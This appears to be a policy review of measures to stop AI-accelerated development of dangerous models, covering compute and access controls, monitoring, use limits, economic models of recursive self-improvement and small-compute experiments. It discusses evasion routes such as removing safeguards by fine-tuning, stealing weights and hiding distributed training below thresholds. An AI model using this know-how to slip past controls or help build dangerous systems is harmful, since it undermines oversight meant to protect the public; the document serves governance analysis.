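# Limiting the use of AI to speed up dangerous model development: the measures and the evidence for them

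## Who might use AI to build dangerous models, and what could stop them

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering needed to build new AI systems. Until recently, that work needed people with rare skills. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier models, the most capable models of the day. A government or company that wanted to build such a model had to hire from this group, and others could notice the hiring. An AI system that does the same work doesn't have to be recruited, and whoever controls it can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

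Most AI research is legitimate. The danger comes from people who can now use AI to speed up their work and who either intend to build a model that could do catastrophic harm or are willing to risk building one. Governments and companies could respond by controlling chips, restricting access to capable models, monitoring for prohibited work, or limiting the use of AI in AI research. How well these measures would work depends a good deal on who the builder is and where they get their AI labour.

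### How AI systems help to build AI systems

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides AI research into two overlapping jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

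AI developers first made wide use of AI in engineering work. By the time of the workshop, many technical staff at the leading companies were spending much of their time with AI coding tools. They were also using models to filter training data and grade other models' answers. One participant described using AI to generate about a thousand training environments (practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error), far more than he could have written himself.

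By November 2026, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure, running experiments and, in some projects, proposing and testing their own ideas. People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) relayed an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with humans directing the experiments. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder that rises from engineering to experiments, ideas and finally strategy. AI systems now do some of the work at the ideas level.

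Full automation, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention, is often called recursive self-improvement. Progress would then accelerate if the returns to research effort, a number called r, were above 1, and die away if r were below 1. Estimates of r so far are uncertain.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Progress in AI has three main inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Algorithms are the methods and code that turn compute into a working model. Data is the material a model learns from, including internet text, worked examples from human experts and, increasingly, synthetic data produced by other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred experts, estimates that building a leading system from scratch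 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Scher argues that restricting compute alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms and data keep increasing what a given stock of chips can do. Automated research makes this problem worse. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a developer can put an improved model back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI labour therefore improves algorithms and data quickly but chips only slowly. This is one reason so many proposals start with chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

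Training means making or changing a model, and inference means running a finished one. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model.

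Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few, and that the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training on that many chips happens in a small number of very large data centres, while inference can happen in any office with a rack of chips.

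### What counts as a dangerous model

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a model that causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop a harmful model.

A model with no knowledge of pathogens or cyberattacks can therefore be dangerous if it is good enough at AI research to produce a successor with that knowledge.

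The argument for drawing the line so early is that the step can't be reversed. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. After training, governments would have to police inference on small clusters. He also thinks a model that automates research is especially tempting to build, because its danger is less apparent than that of a model that can do harm by itself.

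A lot depends on how "substantially" is defined. Today's coding models already help to build their successors, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development on its own. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some found it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others expected it to need costly new data for each field. If the second group is right, a harmful successor would arrive some time after a model that can automate AI research, and a rule that treated the two alike would forbid more than necessary.

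### The actors

A motivated actor is a person, company or state that intends to build a dangerous model, or accepts the danger, and will spend money or break rules to do so. Scher, who asks how governments could verify an international halt to frontier research, plans for three kinds of motivated actor.

Covert state projects are good at secrecy, and outside authorities may not know about their data centres or even that the projects exist.

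Established developers are visible, highly competent and generally law-abiding; Scher's examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek. Competition can be enough to motivate such a company, even if it wishes no one harm. A company that expects its rival to start recursive self-improvement, for example, has an obvious reason to start first. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the decision to start as a game in which another party is making the same choice, and argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

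Rogue academics and poorly resourced groups, perhaps with an ideological motive, might also try to build dangerous models. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through some new approach to AI, if they make any. That seems right for as long as research needs human experts. But Scher also observes that once AI systems can do the research, "only compute is needed". Small groups have been short of both experts and chips, and such systems would leave them short only of chips.

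Insiders might also use AI to build dangerous models. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. An employee may therefore work with a stronger system than any customer can buy. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could use them against existing institutions. Barnett notes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware far more easily than an outsider could. The same is presumably true of the staff who run that hardware.

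*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) offers six attributes for describing these actors more exactly: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the list also applies to AI research. AI labour can replace much of the skill and knowledge and some of the organisational capacity, but it does not supply the chips or the money to buy them.

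### Four routes to AI research labour

An actor can train its own model and depend on nobody else. This option takes the most compute, so in practice it is open to leading developers and states.

An actor can rent a hosted model, which customers use through an account while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can then monitor use, update the safety filters and close accounts. But many developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples, and this can remove the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed them this way from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama 2.

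Third, an actor could copy a model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have accused rivals of doing this through accounts on hosted services. The developer can observe the actor and cut it off while it is a customer, but the actor ends up with model weights of its own.

Finally, an actor can get the weights themselves, by stealing them or, if the model is open-weight, by downloading them. Zhang treats this as the most important boundary, because once an actor has the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, change the filters or withdraw the model. Open-weight models are less capable than closed frontier models, but the gap has narrowed. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier.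 Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

### Four families of measures

Compute controls apply to chips and data centres. They include export controls, chip tracking, customer checks by cloud providers and thresholds on the size of training runs. Access controls govern who can use, copy or hold a capable model. They include checks on account holders, security against theft and decisions not to publish weights. Monitoring means observing models, chips or researchers to detect prohibited work. Use limits are rules on whether, when or how far AI may be used in AI research.

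All four raise the question of verification, or how one party can gain justified confidence that another is following a rule. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. For covert projects, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising. For known companies, Scher favours automated mechanisms, such as AI review of a company's code and classifiers that scan what its models are working on.

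The table shows how each measure applies to the most likely combinations of actor and route. Its entries are inferred from how the measures work, and few have been tested in trials.

| Actor and route | Compute controls | Access controls | Monitoring | Use limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert state project, own model | Slow its growth; miss chips it has already hidden | No effect | Whistleblowers and intelligence services may find it | Weak unless other states can verify |
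| Covert state project, stolen weights | Limit scale; a few chips still run the model | Good security may prevent the theft | Developer may notice the theft, but cannot see later use | Weak unless other states can verify |
| Established developer, own model | Training thresholds apply; sales bans leave existing chips alone | No effect | Auditors, code review and chip monitoring can all work | The most direct measure, given verification |
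| Established developer, copy of a rival's model | Limit the training of the copy | Rival can close accounts | Rival can look for copying | Apply to the copier only if its own government sets them |
| Small group, rented model | Cloud providers can check customers | Provider can refuse service | Provider can scan requests and outputs | Provider can block AI research tasks |
| Small group, downloaded weights | Prevent large training runs, not inference | No effect after publication | Very little on private chips | Legal deterrence only |
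| Insider, employer's model or weights | Employer can ration chips | Internal permissions and weight security | Logs, and colleagues who report | Company rules, if someone checks |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It matches five threats from open-weight models to hardware, software, institutional and liability measures, and no single type of measure covers all five.

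### One chip control against two actors

If a government banned sales of new AI chips, a company that already owns a large stock would keep all of its existing computing capacity. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, with running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. The ban would limit further growth in compute, which would matter a great deal if a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, and much less if it does not. A threshold on training runs, checked by inspectors, could be enforced fairly well against the same company because its chips are in large data centres whose locations are known.

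A small group that has downloaded an open-weight model needs only a few chips to run it, and not many more to try out ideas. Scher cites an analysis in which Barnett traced the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had produced around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". So the sales ban hardly affects the early part of the group's project. It does obstruct the last part, because training a frontier successor from scratch would still take thousands of chips, and many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

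That obstacle shrinks as algorithms improve. Barnett reports estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the rate stays constant and the training run is the same length, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 8 in about six and a half years at the low estimate, and in less than two years at the high one. This range is too wide to plan on. A group that can reach its goal by modifying the downloaded model, without training a new one, does not face the obstacle.

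### How to judge a measure

Delay gained is how much longer an actor takes to succeed with a measure in place than without it. Zhang describes a closely related idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what is already within reach. Based on the AI Security Institute's figures, refusing someone an account with the best hosted model may gain only 4 to 7 months before an equally good open-weight model appears, at least for cyber tasks. This assumes that developers keep publishing weights.

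A measure may also work well on a few actors and miss the rest, so the share of actors it covers matters separately from how well it works on them. In one of Scher's mechanisms, several employees of a company periodically sign statements that no prohibited research is under way. This is cheap, but Scher thinks it would be useless against a highly competent adversary.

Restrictions could do harm beyond the loss of legitimate research. Open-weight models are particularly valuable to people with few resources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and restricting the models would hurt those users first. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly drafted powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Scher lists political repression and excessive surveillance among the dangers of verification.

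Some measures can be reversed, and so can some of the failures they are meant to prevent. A legislature can repeal a rule that proves mistaken, though it cannot recover the time lost to it. Barnett considers subversion of chip monitoring reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and the development or release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He therefore argues for acting before the evidence is clear.

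The strength of the evidence is the hardest test to apply because some of the measures have no track record. For example, Scher expects that outlawing frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls this informal estimate speculative, and it is based only on argument.

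## Theoretical models: does compute or research labour set the pace?

A ban on chip sales delays a motivated actor most when a shortage of compute is holding back its research, while denying it access to a capable model delays it most when it is short of researchers. A government choosing between these controls would therefore want to know which input is scarce, but nobody has measured this well. Economists have instead built models of how labour and compute produce better software, fitted them to the little data available, and asked what happens when AI supplies the labour.

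### The feedback loop

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the level of AI software, measured as efficiency: when A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Let E be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is lower, progress speeds up by less, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

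With human researchers, E depends on hiring. Once AI systems can do all the research, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting a constant times A in place of E, and dividing by A to get the growth rate, leaves

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller, so r, the returns to research effort, is simply the ratio λ/β.

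*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour and compares this with estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, is the only one entirely above 1. The other two extend down to 0.7 and 0.4.

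Chan and colleagues used these figures to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If A starts out doubling every 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster after roughly 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace then takes about five weeks. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, so it must stop holding before then.

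A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. With λ held at 1 and the ratio r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, which is a modest correction. The other weaknesses are more serious.

Counting papers within one field misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design element that owes a lot to computer vision. If outside research grew more slowly than the papers counted, the true r is higher than the estimate. The estimate may also be too high, because compute grew rapidly over the same years and some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only because training runs were getting larger. Chan and colleagues warn that r would then be lower for a developer whose compute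 had stopped growing. The estimates also use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on inference efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since 2022 in place of papers. They found that software efficiency grew slightly more slowly than the combined inputs, which puts r at about 0.96. This method ignores academic research, so it has the same problem as the paper counts. The two results fall on opposite sides of the critical threshold, r = 1, and neither dataset is good enough to justify choosing its result over the other.

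### When labour can make up for lost compute

The feedback model above leaves out experiments. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and economists use a production function to describe how compute and labour combine to produce research. For example, a project might start with one unit of compute for experiments (K = 1), one unit of labour (L = 1) and a research output of 1 (Y = 1). A government then cuts K to 0.25.

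Suppose a control cuts a project's compute (K) from 1 to 0.25, while its research labour (L) starts at 1. If the inputs combine by the harmonic formula, Y = 2KL/(K+L), output falls from 1 to 0.4. Four times as much AI labour raises it to 0.47, and a hundred times as much raises it to just under 0.5, a limit that no amount of labour can exceed. Under the square-root formula, Y = √(KL), output falls to 0.5, and four times as much labour restores it to 1, fully offsetting the control.

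The formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. It is ½ in the harmonic formula and 1 in the square-root formula. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps output.

The example has so far ignored the compute that AI labour itself needs. Suppose half of the project's chips run experiments and the other half run AI researchers. If the project loses three-quarters of all its chips, K and L both fall to a quarter, and so does output under either formula. To return output to 1 under the square-root formula, the project would need to run 16 times as many AI researchers on each remaining chip. Under the harmonic formula, more efficient AI labour helps mainly by freeing chips for experiments, and output could only approach 1 even if the AI researchers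 needed almost no chips. A project that rents a hosted model would lose less output, because its AI labour runs on the provider's chips.

Even if AI labour can easily substitute for compute, an explosion may not follow. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending and used a version of the square-root formula with that weight, Y = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is compute and L is labour. More AI labour always helps in this formula, but with compute fixed it helps so little that r falls to a third of its former value. All of their estimates of r then drop below 1, which is too low for an explosion.

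A ceiling on the speed-up does not guarantee safety, because it may be very high. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considered a formula in which compute and labour are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. Under this formula, with today's compute and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress would speed up at most about 30 times. The ceiling is proportional to compute, so cutting compute to a quarter would still allow a speed-up of seven or eight times. A policymaker who knew only that σ was below 1 therefore could not tell whether compute controls could hold an actor to its present pace.

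### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices AI companies make. When researchers' wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose steeply as compute got cheaper. They estimated σ at 2.58, so compute and research labour looked like strong substitutes.

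They then redefined the compute input as research compute divided by training compute. This measures how many experiments a company can run at close to frontier size, which may be what matters because small tests can mislead. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

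The disagreement comes from whether the price of compute is measured per unit or per near-frontier experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies that spend a growing share on something as its price rises evidently can't do without it.

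Whitfill and Wu also show that the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, but then human researchers alone would already have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

I would be wrong to treat the two estimates as equally sound.

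The frontier-experiments figure rests on much weaker data than the raw-compute figure. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio of research to training compute to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. The raw-compute figure leaves out the growth in the size of models. Barnett's finding that small clusters produced many past innovations supports the raw-compute figure, but only for research that small clusters can do.

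### The models of 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much one generation's gain in ability adds to the next by multiplying the effects of each step, without choosing a production function. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research effort, their equivalent of r, at 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, those 7 points have to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 per cent.

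The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, over a period when models gained 16 points, though they think the engineers very likely overestimated. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to the value of r. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would already be over it.

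The discussion so far concerns software progress on a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research and through the economy, where higher output funds more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time. A country or company that cannot buy or make more chips can make little use of these wider feedback loops and has to rely on software.

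Two other papers identify constraints on the pace of research that r leaves out. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard models put no limit on how fast research can go, given enough researchers. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Only so many researchers can usefully work at once, though better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation leads to a higher but steady growth rate. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises.

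*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If every generation must take at least a month, for example, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and a singularity is impossible however large the gain in each generation. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached.

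This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Ord notes, even a constant tenfold speed-up without an explosion would deliver in each year the progress humans alone would make in a decade.

### The sceptical case

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Explosive progress requires a self-improvement loop that is closed, amplifies itself and loses no efficiency as it runs, and he thinks friction will undermine each condition. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best human researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Adding agents and compute brings more repetition. He also cites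 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress becomes harder as science learns more about intelligence.

The models already represent diminishing returns of this kind as β. Lambert argues that returns diminish more strongly than the estimates suggest, based on experience and reasoning rather than a measurement of the friction. Two of Cunningham's group considered similar obstacles in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also note that Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for faster-than-exponential growth, so part of the dispute is about how to define the term.

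His point about narrow skills is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues agree that AI progress could accelerate in areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and remain slow elsewhere. That would be a serious obstacle to building a broadly capable system, but much less of one to building a model for cyberattacks.

### What the models imply for each measure

Compute controls have some effect in every one of these models, because AI researchers run on chips even if experiments need none. In the simple feedback loop, cutting the chips that run the AI workforce to a quarter makes every stage take 4^λ times as long, which is 4 times if λ is 1 and about 7 times at the estimate of 1.40. Reaching a tenfold acceleration would then take roughly eight to ten years instead of 17 or 23 months, assuming that the actor works alone, copies nothing and never gets its chips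 back. The cut leaves r unchanged, so it delays an explosion but doesn't prevent one. If compute and labour are complements, limited compute also caps the pace of research.

Thresholds on the size of training runs are harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, and in an extreme version of their model, capability stops rising once training compute stops growing. Both points favour a threshold. But if research depends on near-frontier experiments, a threshold also stops the compute needed for each experiment from growing, and a developer with plenty of other chips could run more of them. A threshold would therefore work better with a limit on total research compute.

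Access controls matter most if AI labour can replace compute, especially against actors with few chips. Under the square-root formula, a group with a hundredth of a leading developer's chips would need AI labour 10,000 times as efficient to match the developer's output. If the group could rent labour, it would need only 100 times as much as the developer uses, with no gain in efficiency. Chip controls don't prevent such renting, but account checks can. If the harmonic formula is nearer the truth, extra rented labour soon stops helping, so denying the group access would delay it less.

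Limits on AI use are the only measure here that acts directly on a developer that already has the chips, the model and the staff. Their design depends on what actually slows AI research. If Trammell is right, a cap on the number of AI agents doing research has no effect until it is below the number that can usefully work at once. Ord's result suggests a different rule, a minimum interval between generations, which would prevent a singularity whatever the value of r. The case for this rule is purely mathematical, and a developer could comply while making each generation a bigger jump than the last.

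## Experiments: how much computing power and skill AI research needs

Chip controls hold back a small group only if its research needs more chips than it can get unnoticed. The economic models treat compute and labour as totals, so they don't show how small a useful project can be. Researchers have looked for that minimum in published accounts of past discoveries. They have also given AI agents one or two chips and a deadline to see how much AI research they can do alone.

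### What eight chips can do

The figure of 8 H100-equivalents comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and noted how much hardware the researchers had. He calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under either a legal cap of 8 H100s or a legal cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 (roughly 10²¹ FLOP).

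Eight H100 chips can perform 10²¹ FLOP in a little over three and a half days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the eight together perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ per second. By Barnett's count, all the experiments in the original 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same eight chips could perform in about three and a half hours.

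Papers rarely report failed experiments, so Barnett treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Even if failed experiments raised the total a hundredfold, eight chips could still do the computing for an innovation with a reported total of 10²¹ FLOP in about a year. Researchers with few chips would also run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation. They are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading one training job over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have stopped that work even though a cap on total FLOP would not.

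Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the total computation used has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett calculates that if this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and caps near those levels might then slow research. But researchers with more chips run bigger experiments whether or not they have to, so this growth is poor evidence that they need more computation than before. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same of American export controls, because rival states already have enough chips for this kind of research.

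### Ideas that pay off at scale

Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by their value, which varies widely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to predict text equally well. Each component they tested saved less than half the compute. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. All the changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate gains.

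These numbers are small compared with the usual estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of past models and concluded that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the training run. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, a large training run in 2023, its advantage was roughly 350 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the group could reconstruct. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress of those years may have increased efficiency by a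 factor of 20.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the models tested. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. The group did not test improvements in data, and its analysis stops in 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

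Even so, the two studies are consistent. The transformer, which appears in both, took little computing power to invent but was most valuable to people who could train large models. A small group that made a comparable discovery would gain little until it obtained a large cluster or passed the idea to someone with one. It might also fail to recognise what it had found. For example, the scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from models that were too small. Scher adds that a group becomes easier to detect if it has to test its ideas on more chips.

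So chip controls probably hinder small groups more than Barnett's count suggests. They protect much less against a state that already owns thousands of chips, since it can both make the discoveries and use them.

### How fast a training threshold wears out

Algorithmic progress also weakens any rule that forbids training runs above a certain size. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that such a limit works only while the models people can train below it are harmless, so the government has to keep lowering it.

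Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and the government sets its threshold there. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the low end of the published range, the threshold has to drop to 10²⁴ FLOP after about two years and one month. If it falls 60-fold each year, the high end, the threshold has to drop that far in just under seven months. A regulator who reviewed the limit once a year would find it 3 times too high at the low rate and 60 times too high at the high rate. Gundlach's reconstruction implies a slower rate of 2.1 times a year, at which the same drop would be needed after about three years.

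A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have caught one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models but missed DeepSeek-V3, which performed at least as well and came out only five months later. DeepSeek reported training its model in 2.8 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), while Meta used 30.8 million. The chips were of similar speed, so assuming 40 per cent utilisation, the runs used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but it would have to be more than twice as high for the model to exceed the threshold.

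Progress may be slower than the historical rates if a threshold is actually enforced. Training budgets grew about fourfold a year over the period these estimates cover, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas at ever larger scale. Freezing the size of training runs would stop that part of the progress but not the gains that are independent of scale. Nobody has measured how quickly those gains would continue under a freeze.

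### Training across scattered chips

A threshold is easiest to enforce when a large training run has to take place in a large data centre. Chips in a data centre normally exchange results after every training step, over very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps between exchanges, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

Published distributed training runs have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model that contributors on three continents trained together, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP. By 2026, developers had trained a model with 72 billion parameters in a distributed run, which the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* covered. If they used the standard 20 tokens per parameter,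 the run took around 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be ten times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a sixteenth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

A cluster of eight H100s running for six months at 40 per cent utilisation supplies about 5 × 10²² FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 200 such clusters, or 1,600 chips, before allowing for any losses from slow connections. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would reduce that to 20 clusters. Hiding and coordinating 200 clusters is a serious undertaking, but an actor who could hide one might well manage 20.

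Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. The public runs are weak evidence about secret ones because their organisers recruited openly and had no reason to disguise what they were doing. The results show that the method works at this size, but not whether anyone could use it unnoticed.

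### AI agents on a small budget

A group that starts from downloaded weights can skip pre-training and needs only post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into one that follows instructions or has a particular skill. Barnett's count and Gundlach's experiments did not cover post-training, but several recent tests have measured how well AI agents can do it.

An earlier benchmark, RE-Bench (2024), gave agents and human experts the same seven research engineering problems. Agents of that generation scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents, which had progressed quickly at first and then stalled.

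*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set a longer and more open task. Each agent had ten hours to raise a small base model's score on a particular test of mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing or medical advice. It got one H100 and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Ten hours on one H100 comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a seventieth of what eight chips supply in four days, and renting the chip cost at most $30 per attempt.

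The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The official versions of the same models, which expert teams had post-trained with far more compute, averaged 51.1 per cent. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples before the questions, the models scored 18.1 per cent without any further training, so the agent may mostly have taught them to answer in the right format.

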